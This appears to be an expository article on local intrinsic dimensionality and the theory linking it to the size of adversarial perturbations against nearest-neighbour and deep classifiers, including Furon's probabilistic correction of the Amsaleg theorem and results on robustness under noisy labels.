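# Local intrinsic dimensionality and the adversarial vulnerability of classifiers

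## Local intrinsic dimensionality, nearest neighbours and adversarial perturbations

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast data points accumulate around a given point as the distance from it grows. It comes from research on similarity search, the task of finding the stored items most like a given one, where it describes how hard it is to tell near items from slightly farther ones. Since 2016, a line of theory has used LID to explain why an attacker can often change a machine-learning classifier's answer by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice. According to this theory, the higher the LID around an input, the smaller the alteration an attacker needs.

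Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues first made the argument, for one very simple kind of classifier, in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2016). The journal version, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020), moved the analysis from classification to search. Furon, one of the co-authors, later rederived the result in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality neighborhood* (2022) and found that the main theorem was stated too strongly.

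### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each label, and the borders between them are its decision boundaries.

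An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to move it across a classifier's decision boundary. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the input but not the trained model. In one well-known case, a vision system classifies a slightly altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

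Researchers mostly use one of two norms to judge whether a perturbation is small. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. (The ℓ in these names is unrelated to the ℓ that stands for LID below.) Perturbations with the same ℓ2 norm can have very different ℓ∞ norms. Adding 0.01 to every one of 3,072 pixel values gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55. Adding 0.55 to only one pixel value gives the same ℓ2 norm, but an ℓ∞ norm 55 times as large. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, makes the norm and the permitted radius part of what robustness means, since the word has no definite meaning without them.

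The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which lets each colour value change by at most eight of its 255 steps. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also use this setting in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Nobody can try every perturbation, so in practice researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors.

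### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour classifier is one of the simplest classifiers. It stores the labelled examples and does no further training. Given a new input, it computes the distance to every stored example and returns the most common label among the k closest. If k is 5 and the closest examples are three cats and two dogs, it returns "cat". If k is 1, it returns the label of the closest example.

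An example's neighbour rank is its position when the examples are ordered by distance from the input. To fool a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, an attacker has to move the input until an example with a different label has rank 1. The theory starts with this classifier because only distances matter, so a result about how distances behave around a point also applies to how far the attacker has to move it.

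Nearest-neighbour search is also widely used outside classification. Furon gives the example of social networks that compare each upload with a collection of forbidden or copyrighted material. To get past the filter, an uploader needs the matching item to drop out of the upload's list of close neighbours, which does not involve class labels.

### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

A flat sheet of paper curled into a loose spiral forms a shape that researchers call the Swiss roll. Locating a point on it takes three coordinates in the room but only two on the paper, one along the sheet and one across it. The ambient dimension D is the number of coordinates used to record each data point, here three. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, here two.

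The same is true of photographs, on a larger scale. Most ways of filling in 3,072 colour values produce something like television static, and recognisable pictures take up a very thin part of the space of possible images. Salvatore and colleagues put the intrinsic dimension of the natural images in each CIFAR-10 class at about 20.

Explanations of adversarial examples use both ambient dimension, D, and LID, and the two are easy to confuse. A familiar argument concerns ambient dimension. Suppose a classifier's score responds roughly linearly to each pixel. If an attacker nudges every pixel in the harmful direction, each change has a tiny effect, but the effects add up. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that with enough coordinates, the total can exceed the classifier's margin. The LID argument concerns a different quantity, which depends only on the distances between points. Adding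 a thousand coordinates, all zero, to a data set would raise D by a thousand but leave those distances, and therefore LID, unchanged.

### The definition of LID

In a space of m dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2 to the power m, so the radii and volumes of two balls of different sizes determine m. Karger and Ruhl adapted this to finite data by counting the points in each ball instead of measuring its volume. Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, replaced the count with a probability, which gave LID its present form.

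Fix a reference point, and let F(r) be the probability that a data point drawn at random lies within distance r of it. Write F′(r) for the rate at which F rises at r. Then

ID_F(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r)

and LID, written ℓ, is the limit of ID_F(r) as r shrinks to zero, where that limit exists. The formula compares two relative changes: if the radius grows by one per cent, the share of data inside it grows by about ID_F(r) per cent.

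The simplest case is a power law, F(r) = c·r^ℓ, for some constant c. Multiplying its derivative, F′(r) = c·ℓ·r^(ℓ−1), by r and dividing by F(r) cancels everything except ℓ, so the local intrinsic dimensionality is ℓ at every radius. Doubling the radius multiplies the expected number of neighbours by 2^ℓ, which is 4 when ℓ = 2 and 1,048,576 when ℓ = 20. Increasing the radius by 10 per cent multiplies the expected number by 1.21 when ℓ = 2 and by about 6.7 when ℓ = 20.

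Houle proves that for essentially any smooth distribution of distances, the ratio F(r)/F(w) approaches the power law (r/w)^ℓ when both radii are small. Close enough to the reference point, the single number ℓ therefore describes how the neighbours spread out. Points scattered evenly on a surface of dimension ℓ would show the same growth.

LID is only roughly the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. If the neighbours follow a Gaussian distribution on a flat d′-dimensional subspace through the reference point, LID equals d′, but Furon warns that the converse does not hold. For example, if points in a plane have a density proportional to 1/r near the reference point, where r is the distance to that point, then F is proportional to r and LID is 1, although the plane has two dimensions. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues note in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*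 (2021) that LID need not be a whole number on real data. LID also depends on the choice of distance. Replacing Euclidean distance with its square halves LID without changing the neighbours' ranking. An LID value therefore means little without the distance and space used to measure it.

### Estimating LID from data

Nobody has access to F itself, only to a finite sample. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, derived several estimators, and the one in general use comes from maximum likelihood, that is, from choosing the ℓ under which the observed distances would have been most probable. It has the form that statisticians know as the Hill estimator. With r₁ to r_k the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order,

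estimated ℓ = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ ln(r_i / r_k) ]

where the sum runs over all k neighbours. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of some point lie at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithms of the ratios to the largest distance are −0.693, −0.357, −0.223, −0.105 and 0. Their mean is −0.276, and the estimate is 1/0.276, or about 3.6. Had the distances bunched closer to 1.0, the logarithms would have been nearer zero and the estimate higher.

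The estimate is noisy and depends on the number of neighbours used. Dropping the farthest of the five and repeating the sum gives 4.2. The standard error is roughly ℓ divided by the square root of k, or 10 per cent of the true value at 100 neighbours. Amsaleg and colleagues found that estimates on synthetic distances settled at about 100 neighbours. But a larger k includes points farther from the reference point, where the power law may no longer hold. Only a denser data set eases both this problem and the noise.

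In their tests on shapes of known dimension, the estimates were sometimes far off. For the Swiss roll, whose true dimension is 2, the average estimate was 2.49 from 1,000 points and 1.96 from 10,000. For a flat 20-dimensional space, it was 12.4 from 1,000 points and 14.5 from 10,000. These large underestimates occur in the high-LID range, which matters most to the argument about vulnerability. Comparisons between points, made with the same estimator and the same k, are more reliable than the absolute values.

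On real data, LID estimates are far below the ambient dimension. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixel values each, Amsaleg and colleagues used 10,000 reference points with 1,000 neighbours each and found a mean LID of 6.3. The standard deviation across the points was 2.7. With 1,000 neighbours, estimation noise should be only about 3 per cent of each value, so most of the spread looks like real variation across the data. This variation is the reason to measure dimensionality locally, because if vulnerability follows LID, some inputs in a data set should be easier to attack than others.

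### The argument in five premises

The argument that high LID makes classifiers vulnerable has five steps, the last of which is the conclusion. The first two are mathematical claims about distances, while the third and fourth depend on the labels and on the network in question.

1. High LID makes neighbour distances nearly equal. Under the power law, half of the points inside any radius w lie farther out than 0.71w when ℓ is 2, and farther out than 0.97w when ℓ is 20. Houle shows that LID and the difficulty of telling points apart by distance are the same quantity, so this step is close to a restatement of the definition, valid near the reference point.

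2. So a small displacement changes ranks. If the hundredth neighbour is scarcely farther away than the first, a short move towards the reference point puts it first. "Short" here is relative: the theory divides the length of the move by the original distance between the two points. A move of 5 per cent may still be long in absolute terms if the neighbours are far away, and it is an absolute length that a limit such as 8/255 restricts.

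3. Changed ranks change labels. For a nearest-neighbour classifier this holds when the example that moves up the list carries a different label from the ones it displaces. If all the close neighbours are cats, reshuffling them leaves the answer at "cat".

4. Small changes to the input can produce these small displacements in feature space. A deep network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and the lists that come out of a given layer are points in that layer's feature space. Systems that search for neighbours often do so there and not among raw pixels, but the attacker can edit only the pixels. Furon treats the ease of moving a feature vector and the effect of the move on its neighbours as two separate weak points, and proves results about the second alone.

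5. So deep classifiers are more vulnerable where LID is high. Most deep networks never look up a neighbour when they assign a label, so this step needs some reason to think that their decision boundaries behave like those of a nearest-neighbour rule. Amsaleg and colleagues claimed a formal result in 2016 only for the one-neighbour classifier, and offered what they had to say about classifiers in general as a discussion of its implications.

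## How far a point must move to change its neighbour rank

A reference point q, such as an image submitted to a search engine, has n stored points around it. One of them lies at distance x from q and has neighbour rank k_x, say 100. An attacker wants to alter that point to give it a better rank k_t, say 1. The point that currently holds rank k_t lies at a smaller distance t from q, so the attacker succeeds by bringing the altered point to within t of q.

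The shortest way there is a straight line. A move of length s reduces the distance to q by at most s, and by exactly s only if it heads directly for q. The attacker therefore needs a move of length x − t at the least. Dividing this by the original distance gives the relative perturbation, written δ:

δ = 1 − t/x

If the hundredth neighbour is at distance 10 and the first at distance 8, the hundredth must move a fifth of the way to q to be as close as the first. This fraction depends on the ratio t/x, which LID estimates.

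### From ranks to distances

Close to q, the share of data within a given distance follows the power law, so F(t)/F(x) is approximately (t/x)^ℓ. The ranks give a second estimate of the same quantity. Since k_t of the n points lie within distance t, F(t) is about k_t/n, and in the same way F(x) is about k_x/n. The n cancels in the ratio, which leaves

(t/x)^ℓ ≈ k_t/k_x, and so t/x ≈ (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ)

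Putting this into the expression for δ gives the central result of the theory:

δ ≈ 1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ)

To move from rank 100 to rank 1, the point must enter a smaller ball around q that holds a hundredth as many points. When ℓ is 2, that ball has a tenth of the original radius, so the point must move 90 per cent of the way to q. When ℓ is 20, the ball has 79 per cent of the original radius, because nearly all the neighbours lie in the outer shell, and the point must move only 21 per cent of the way. The table gives δ for three starting ranks.

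| LID (ℓ) | Rank 10 to rank 1 | Rank 100 to rank 1 | Rank 1,000 to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The perturbations at the low end of the table are not small. At the MNIST digits' mean LID of 6.3, the formula gives δ = 0.52 for a move from rank 100 to rank 1, which is about half the distance to the reference point. Errors in estimating LID also affect δ. The estimate of 12.4 for the flat 20-dimensional sample gives a δ of 0.31 when it should be 0.21.

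For large ℓ there is a simpler form. The quantity (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ) equals e^(−z), with z = ln(k_x/k_t)/ℓ, and e^(−z) is close to 1 − z when z is small. Hence

δ ≈ ln(k_x/k_t)/ℓ

For a move from rank 100 to rank 1, the numerator is 4.61. The approximation gives 0.23 at ℓ = 20 and 0.092 at ℓ = 50, close to the full formula's 0.21 and 0.088. At ℓ = 5 it is too inaccurate to use, giving 0.92 when the full formula gives 0.60.

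In *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of k-NN classifiers*, a short note later expanded into the 2022 proof, Furon (2020) infers from this form that ℓ has more influence on δ than the ratio of the ranks does. Doubling ℓ halves δ, but at a fixed ℓ the ratio must be squared to double δ. When ℓ is large, moving to first place from rank 10,000 therefore requires a δ only about twice as large as moving there from rank 100.

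The moves described so far are aimed at q, whereas a random move of the same length takes the point further from q. In a space with many coordinates, a random direction is almost at right angles to the line between the two points, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance grows from x to about x·√(1 + δ²). With δ = 0.21, the distance grows by about 2 per cent, which at ℓ = 20 is enough to push the point from rank 100 to about rank 150. Ranks are sensitive in both directions when LID is high, but an attacker who wants a better rank needs to know the direction of q.

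### The theorem and its four cases

In their 2016 paper, Amsaleg and colleagues showed that "in expectation" an attacker can turn a test point's k-th nearest neighbour into its nearest one by adding an amount of noise that shrinks as LID rises. They presented the paper at a forensics and security workshop in December 2017. The journal article restated the result as a limit theorem about ranks.

The theorem has three conditions. The distribution of distances must be smooth, so that LID exists. LID must vary continuously, so that points very close together have nearly the same value. The number of data points must go to infinity while the ranks k_x and k_t stay fixed. Under these conditions, a relative perturbation greater than 1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ) is enough to move a point from rank k_x to rank k_t.

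The third condition is needed because the power law holds only near the reference point. As the collection grows, the hundredth neighbour gets closer, and eventually both neighbours lie where the power law is accurate. Real collections are finite, so the formula is an approximation that works best when k_x is a small fraction of n.

In the derivation above, the attacker moved a stored point while the reference point stayed fixed. In the journal article, the attacker moves the query, the item for which the search engine or classifier looks up neighbours. Amsaleg and colleagues distinguish two directions of movement, towards a target point or away from it, and two ways of ranking. The query-centric ranking orders the data by distance from the query, and the attacker is concerned with the target's rank. The target-centric ranking orders the data by distance from the target, and the attacker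 is concerned with the query's rank. The two ranks can differ. For example, if three points lie on a line at 0, 3 and 4, the point at 3 is the nearest neighbour of the point at 0, but the nearest neighbour of the point at 3 is the point at 4.

Each of the four combinations matches something an attacker might want:

- Closer, query-centric. The attacker alters a search image so that a chosen stored image comes up first. Furon, in *SAIDA*, a set of lecture slides, uses an attack by Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) as the illustration. They altered an innocent-looking picture, such as one of a flower, until an image search returned the same results as for a hidden target picture.
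- Farther, query-centric. This is what the uploader in the filtering example needs.
- Closer, target-centric. A seller alters a product photograph so that it appears among the pictures most similar to a bestseller.
- Farther, target-centric. The owner of a photograph alters it so that it no longer appears in the list of pictures similar to another one.

The target-centric cases are simpler to prove. The target and all the points around it don't move, so the derivation above applies with the target as the reference point, and ℓ in the formula is the LID at the target. For a fixed rank, the target and the query get closer as the collection grows. By continuity, their LIDs are equal in the limit, so the formula can use either value.

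In the query-centric cases the query itself moves, so its distances to all the other points change at once. If it moves a fraction δ of the way towards the target, the ball around its new position that just reaches the target lies entirely inside the corresponding ball around its old position. The only points now closer to the query than the target are those in the smaller ball, and all of them were closer before the move too. If the data are spread evenly through the larger ball, the smaller one holds a share (1 − δ)^ℓ of its points, the same share as when the stored point moves and the query stays still.

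Moving away turns the ratio over. A point that has to fall from rank k_x to a worse rank k_t must end up beyond the distance t, which is now larger than x. The relative perturbation is t/x − 1, or approximately

δ ≈ (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ) − 1

For a move from rank 1 to rank 100, this gives 1.51 at ℓ = 5, 0.58 at ℓ = 10, 0.26 at ℓ = 20 and 0.10 at ℓ = 50. The gap between the first and hundredth neighbours is the same length in either direction, but these values are higher than those for moving closer because they are relative to the starting distance, which is shorter for a point that begins at rank 1. The difference is small at high LID, where both formulas approach the same logarithm divided by ℓ.

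### Furon's proof

Furon assumes that the distances from q are independent draws from a single distribution F, and that F is regularly varying at zero. Regular variation means that as x shrinks to zero, the ratio F((1 − δ)x)/F(x) approaches (1 − δ)^ℓ for every δ between 0 and 1. Furon makes no assumptions about how the points are arranged in space.

The second assumption is the power law in ratio form. It is slightly weaker than the smoothness condition in the earlier theorem, and it allows distributions that are not quite power laws, such as one that behaves like r^ℓ multiplied by a logarithm. Furon justifies the assumption with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Neighbour distances are the smallest values in a large sample of non-negative numbers, and the lower end of such a distribution should vary regularly.

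The first assumption can fail when the neighbours are of two kinds. For example, a collection of web images may contain one near-copy of the query and many unrelated pictures. If the copy is a tenth as far from the query as the hundredth neighbour is, that neighbour must move 90 per cent of the way to the query to overtake the copy, however high the LID of the other pictures. Such mixtures make an attack harder than the formula predicts, and Furon suspects that they occur in some of the web-scale collections on which the formula did poorly.

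The ranks 100 and 1 illustrate the main step of the proof. If the hundredth neighbour is at a fixed distance x from q, the distances of the 99 nearer points are independent draws from the part of F below x. Each of these points has a score F(d)/F(x), where d is its distance from q. The scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of F, as percentile ranks are. By the second assumption, each score is also close to (d/x)^ℓ. So (t/x)^ℓ, the score of the nearest neighbour, behaves like the smallest of 99 random numbers between 0 and 1.

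In general it behaves like the k_t-th smallest of k_x − 1 such numbers. Statisticians call its distribution Beta(k_t, k_x − k_t). With B for a random number drawn from it, t/x behaves like B^(1/ℓ), and the perturbation that the attacker needs converges in distribution:

δ → 1 − B^(1/ℓ), with B ~ Beta(k_t, k_x − k_t)

This treats x as fixed, but in a random collection x is random too. Furon writes the exact distribution of δ for a collection of n points as an average over the possible values of F(x), which has mean k_x/(n + 1). As n grows, only values of F(x) near zero matter, and the second assumption applies there. Furon then approximates the average using Laplace's method, a standard technique for such integrals. If F were an exact power law at every distance, the result would hold for any n. Furon found that convergence was slow on real collections.

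The mean of B is k_t/k_x. Putting this mean in place of the random B gives back 1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ), the formula from the earlier theorem. For moving away, from rank k_x to a worse rank k_t, Furon obtains the matching result:

δ → B^(−1/ℓ) − 1, with B ~ Beta(k_x, k_t − k_x)

### A probability of success

Furon's objection to the journal article's theorem is that if the required perturbation is random, no fixed amount below 1 is certain to be enough. The theorem guarantees success once δ exceeds a threshold, but t/x does not converge to one value as the collection grows, as this guarantee would require. More data bring both the first and the hundredth neighbour closer to q, but the ratio of their distances still depends on where only 100 points fall.

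For a move from rank 100 to rank 1 at ℓ = 10, the theorem's threshold is 0.37, so the altered point ends up at 63 per cent of its original distance. It becomes the nearest neighbour only if none of the 99 originally closer points lies within that radius. Each does so with probability 0.63^10, or one in a hundred. The chance that all 99 lie farther out is 0.99^99, about 37 per cent, so an attacker who applies exactly the theorem's perturbation will fail more often than not.

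This 37 per cent does not depend on ℓ, because the formula always shrinks the ball until it holds a hundredth of the points on average. The chance of success at the theorem's threshold does change with the ranks, and is 46 per cent for a move from rank 100 to rank 10.

When the move from rank 100 fails to put the altered point first, it usually puts it second or third. The point ranks first with probability 37 per cent, second with 37 per cent, third with 18 per cent, and fourth or worse with 8 per cent. Missing first place would matter little to someone who wants an item on the first page of search results, but second place is not enough to fool a one-nearest-neighbour classifier.

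The original formula is right if a point's rank is defined as the number of data points expected within its distance, n·F(r), instead of the number actually found there. In the limit, the threshold perturbation then takes this expected rank from k_x to k_t with no randomness. The journal article may have been written with a similar definition in mind. Furon's slides reproduce figures from a manuscript of the article whose captions use the term "distributional rank" and write it as a value of F. The same figures, for simulated collections of a million points, show attack success as a probability and add the theorem's value as a "theoretical sufficiency bound". Furon's correction applies when the bound is read as a guarantee about the rank in an actual collection.

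The difference is clear in small samples. For the five neighbours in the earlier estimation example, with an estimated LID of 3.6, the formula gives δ = 0.36 for moving the fifth neighbour into first place. The δ needed for the actual distances is 0.50, because the nearest point happens to be rather close.

With the full distribution, an attacker can choose a probability of success and solve for the perturbation. When the goal is rank 1, the probability is

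(1 − (1 − δ)^ℓ)^(k_x − 1)

For rank 100 to rank 1, this formula and Furon's expression for the mean give the following values.

| LID (ℓ) | Threshold in the theorem | Median δ | Mean δ | δ for a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

At ℓ = 10 the median is 0.39 and the mean is 0.40, so the threshold of 0.37 is only slightly low for the typical case. A 90 per cent chance of success requires a larger perturbation of 0.50, and a 99 per cent chance requires 0.60, which is the value the theorem gives for ℓ = 5.

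The threshold is below the mean whenever ℓ is greater than 1, because the theorem in effect averages B and then takes the ℓ-th root. Since the root is a concave function, this gives a larger value than taking the root first and then averaging. The theorem therefore overstates t/x and understates δ. According to Furon's series approximation for the mean, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k_t, so it is widest when the target rank is 1. For a move from rank 100 to rank 10 at ℓ = 10, the threshold is 0.206 and the mean is 0.209.

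### The dependence on LID after the correction

With the correction, δ still falls as LID rises. The distribution of B depends only on the two ranks, and ℓ affects δ only through the root. For large ℓ, δ is close to −ln(B)/ℓ, so its mean, median and every other percentile fall in proportion to 1/ℓ. The correction does change the constant. For ranks 100 and 1, the average of −ln(B) is 5.18, whereas the earlier formula has ln(100) = 4.61. At high LID the theorem's threshold is therefore about 11 per cent below the mean, and this percentage barely changes as LID rises further.

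Furon adds that the required perturbation varies less around its mean as ℓ grows. For ranks 100 and 1, the standard deviation of δ falls from 0.07 at ℓ = 10 to 0.02 at ℓ = 50. An attacker can therefore predict the necessary δ with a smaller error, relative to the distance x, when the data has high LID.

The mean also falls, at least as fast as the spread, so the spread does not narrow relative to the mean. At ℓ = 10, a 90 per cent chance of success requires a perturbation 27 per cent larger than an even chance does, and at ℓ = 50 it requires one 35 per cent larger. Larger ranks do make the outcome more predictable in this sense. At high LID, the standard deviation is about 25 per cent of the mean for a move from rank 100 to rank 1, 13 per cent from rank 100 to rank 10, and 4 per cent from rank 1,000 to rank 100.

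A further complication in both the theorem and Furon's version is that δ is a fraction of x, and x itself can change with LID. If n = 1,000,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 with q at the centre, the k-th neighbour typically lies about (k/n)^(1/ℓ) from q. For the hundredth neighbour, this distance is 0.16 when ℓ is 5 and 0.63 when ℓ is 20. As ℓ rises, the neighbours move away from the centre and crowd together near the edge of the ball. The gap between the first and hundredth neighbours grows from about 0.095 at ℓ = 5 to 0.147 at ℓ = 10, then shrinks to 0.130 at ℓ = 20 and 0.073 at ℓ = 50.

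In this example, δ falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.09, while the actual length of the move first grows by half and then shrinks. An attacker limited to moves of length 0.1 would typically succeed at ℓ = 5, fail at ℓ = 10 and ℓ = 20, and succeed again at ℓ = 50.

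## From a changed rank to a changed label

As Furon points out, the rank theorem covers only a collection of points and their distances from a query, without labels. Premise 3, that changed ranks change labels, therefore depends on where the classes lie.

### The distance to the decision boundary

Let q be a photograph of a cat, a the nearest stored cat, and b a stored dog that is farther away. The points equally far from a and b form a flat boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. The shortest way for q to reach this boundary is to move parallel to the line from a to b. At the start, the squared distance to b exceeds the squared distance to a by ‖q−b‖² − ‖q−a‖². A move of length s in this direction reduces the difference by 2s‖a−b‖. It reaches zero when

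s = (‖q−b‖² − ‖q−a‖²) / (2‖a−b‖)

Suppose the cat is at distance 8 from q and the dog at distance 10, in directions at right angles to each other. Then ‖a−b‖ is √164, or about 12.8, and s is 36/25.6, or 1.41. The move brings the dog from 10 to 8.95 and pushes the cat from 8 to 8.95. If the attacker moved the stored dog instead, it would have to move by 2. Moving the query takes a shorter move here because it changes both distances at once.

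The direction of the two points matters as much as their distances. The boundary is 1 away from q if the cat and the dog are on opposite sides of q, and 9 away if they are in the same direction with the cat nearer. Opposite sides give the smallest possible distance s to the boundary, because ‖a−b‖ is at most the sum of the two points' distances from q, by the triangle inequality, and so s is at least half the difference between those distances. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) states this as a guarantee that if the nearest example of another class is farther away than the nearest example of the correct class by some margin, no perturbation shorter than half that margin changes the label.

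Real collections contain more than one cat, and the attacker has to move q closer to the dog than to any of them. Suppose a second cat lies at distance 8.5, on the opposite side of q from the first. The move of 1.41 away from the first cat now brings q towards the second, which becomes the nearest neighbour, so the label stays "cat". The shortest move that works has length 1.62 and ends at a corner where two boundaries meet. The formula for a single pair therefore gives only a lower bound on how far q must move to make that dog its nearest neighbour.

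Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, gave the first algorithm that finds the exact size of the smallest change to q that changes its label under a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. For each stored point of another class, it computes the distance from q to the region in which that point is nearer than every point of q's own class, and takes the smallest of these distances. On 100 such problems from MNIST, the closest point of the region lay, on average, on about 50 of some 7,600 boundaries. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, whereas the same problem for common neural networks is NP-hard. They also showed that an earlier shortcut, which searched only along straight lines from q to stored points of other classes, can overestimate this minimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

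When many neighbours are spread evenly in many dimensions, any two of them lie in nearly perpendicular directions as seen from q. If the dog is slightly farther away than a single cat, the attacker must move q by about 0.71 times the gap between their distances to change the label. With ten equally near cats, the attacker must move q by about 0.95 times the gap, because moving away from all ten at once helps little. The rank formula, which uses the whole gap, is then a good approximation to the distance needed to change the label.

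### The rank of the nearest point from another class

The difficulty of changing the label depends on both LID and the starting rank of the nearest stored point from another class, so an attacker cannot tell from LID alone which of two inputs is easier to flip. Doubling ℓ while squaring the rank leaves the formula's value unchanged, so an input with an LID of 10 and the nearest dog at rank 10 is as hard to flip as one with an LID of 20 and the nearest dog at rank 100. If the dog in the second case is at rank 1,000 instead, the input with the higher LID is harder to flip, at 0.29 against 0.21. This rank is higher for inputs deep inside a class than for inputs near its edge, so a test of whether LID predicts vulnerability has to separate the effect of LID from the effect of rank.

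A vote among k neighbours makes the attacker's task harder. With k = 5 and two classes, at least three of the five nearest points have to be dogs. If the three dogs lie in perpendicular directions from q, the best move towards all of them approaches each at only 1/√3 the rate of a direct approach, so it has to be about 1.7 times as long to close the same gap. If they lie in roughly the same direction, one move approaches them all almost directly, and the vote adds little difficulty.

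Changing the list of neighbours also takes a much smaller perturbation than changing the vote. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) proves that the set of k nearest neighbours, and hence the vote, cannot change if the perturbation is below a certain limit. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the limit is half the difference between the distances to neighbours k and k + 1. At ℓ = 20, the sixth neighbour is typically less than 1 per cent farther away than the fifth, so this guarantee covers only very small perturbations. But if all five neighbours are cats, replacing one with another cat or a dog does not change the outcome of the vote. The smallest perturbation that changes a vote is hard to compute exactly because the number of combinations of neighbours grows exponentially with k, and Wang, Liu and colleagues obtained only upper and lower bounds.

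### Relative and absolute displacement

These perturbation sizes are relative, whereas a limit on perturbations, such as an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, is a fixed length. The table extends the earlier example, a million points spread evenly through a ball with q at the centre, to more values of ℓ and a second choice of scale. The second column gives the gap between the first and hundredth neighbours as a share of the distance to the hundredth. The third gives the same gap as a length in a ball of radius 1. The last gives its length when the ball's radius increases with ℓ to keep the standard deviation of every coordinate at 1.

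| LID (ℓ) | Relative gap | Gap in a ball of radius 1 | Gap with standardised coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.147 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.073 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.41 |

The relative gap falls as ℓ grows. The absolute gap starts out small, because in two dimensions a million points are packed so densely around q that even the hundredth nearest is only 0.01 away. The absolute gap peaks near ℓ = 11 in the ball of radius 1, and near ℓ = 20 with standardised coordinates. At ℓ = 100, an attacker still has to move several times as far as at ℓ = 2.

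The result of this illustration depends on how the data are scaled. If the distance to the first neighbour were the same at every ℓ, the absolute gap would always fall as ℓ increases, as the relative gap does. No choice of scale is correct for all data, so comparing two real data sets requires the measured distances as well as the LID.

Furon notes that for fixed ranks the absolute perturbation goes to zero as the collection grows, whatever the LID. It shrinks more slowly when LID is higher, because neighbour distances shrink in proportion to n^(−1/ℓ). With a thousand times as much data, these distances fall by a factor of 32 when ℓ is 2 and a factor of 2 when ℓ is 10, but by only 13 per cent when ℓ is 50.

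### Noisy labels

The rank theorem keeps the ranks fixed while the collection grows without limit. The nearest dog can stay at about rank 10 only if cats and dogs are mixed at every scale around q. This happens when labels are noisy, so that even a point in the middle of the cats has some chance of being labeled "dog".

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) studied this case for two classes in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*. They define the robustness radius of an input as the distance to the closest point that the classifier labels differently. Their main negative result is that if k stays fixed as the training set grows, the robustness radius converges to zero at any input where both labels have a probability above zero. The result assumes that the label probabilities and the density of the data vary smoothly.

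The proof relies on chance clusters of the less likely label. Suppose each training example near q is a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1, and that k is 5. The chance that five neighbouring examples are all dogs is one in 100,000. But with enough data, any small ball around q contains far more than 100,000 separate groups of five, and almost certainly one of them is all dogs. The attacker moves q into the middle of that group. The attacker needs only a majority to win the vote, and about one group in 120 has at least three dogs.

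This loss of robustness does not show up in accuracy. With a tenth of the labels wrong, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on unlimited data would still match the label of a fresh example 82 per cent of the time. The result does not depend on dimension either. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri remark that it also holds for data on a lower-dimensional surface, and the argument about coincidences works even for points along a line, where ℓ is 1. So in the setting that best fits the rank theorem, a classifier with fixed k loses all its robustness as n grows, whatever the LID, and because of the n^(−1/ℓ) rate it tends to do so more slowly where LID is high.

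A larger k removes the coincidences. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that if k grows at least as fast as √(D·n·log n), where D is the ambient dimension, the average label in every group of k neighbours is close to its expected value. The classifier then becomes as robust as the Bayes optimal classifier, which always returns the more probable label. Without the unknown constant, this expression is about 22,800 for the 60,000 training images of MNIST and about 40,800 for the 50,000 of CIFAR-10. They call the required k too high for practical use and leave open whether it must grow so fast.

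As an alternative, they prune the training set and use a single neighbour. Their algorithm first keeps every example whose label matches a clear majority of the surrounding examples, provided that all its neighbours within a chosen distance r have the same majority around them. It then adds as many of the remaining examples as it can while keeping examples with different labels more than r apart. This removes isolated examples surrounded by another class and opens a gap between the classes.

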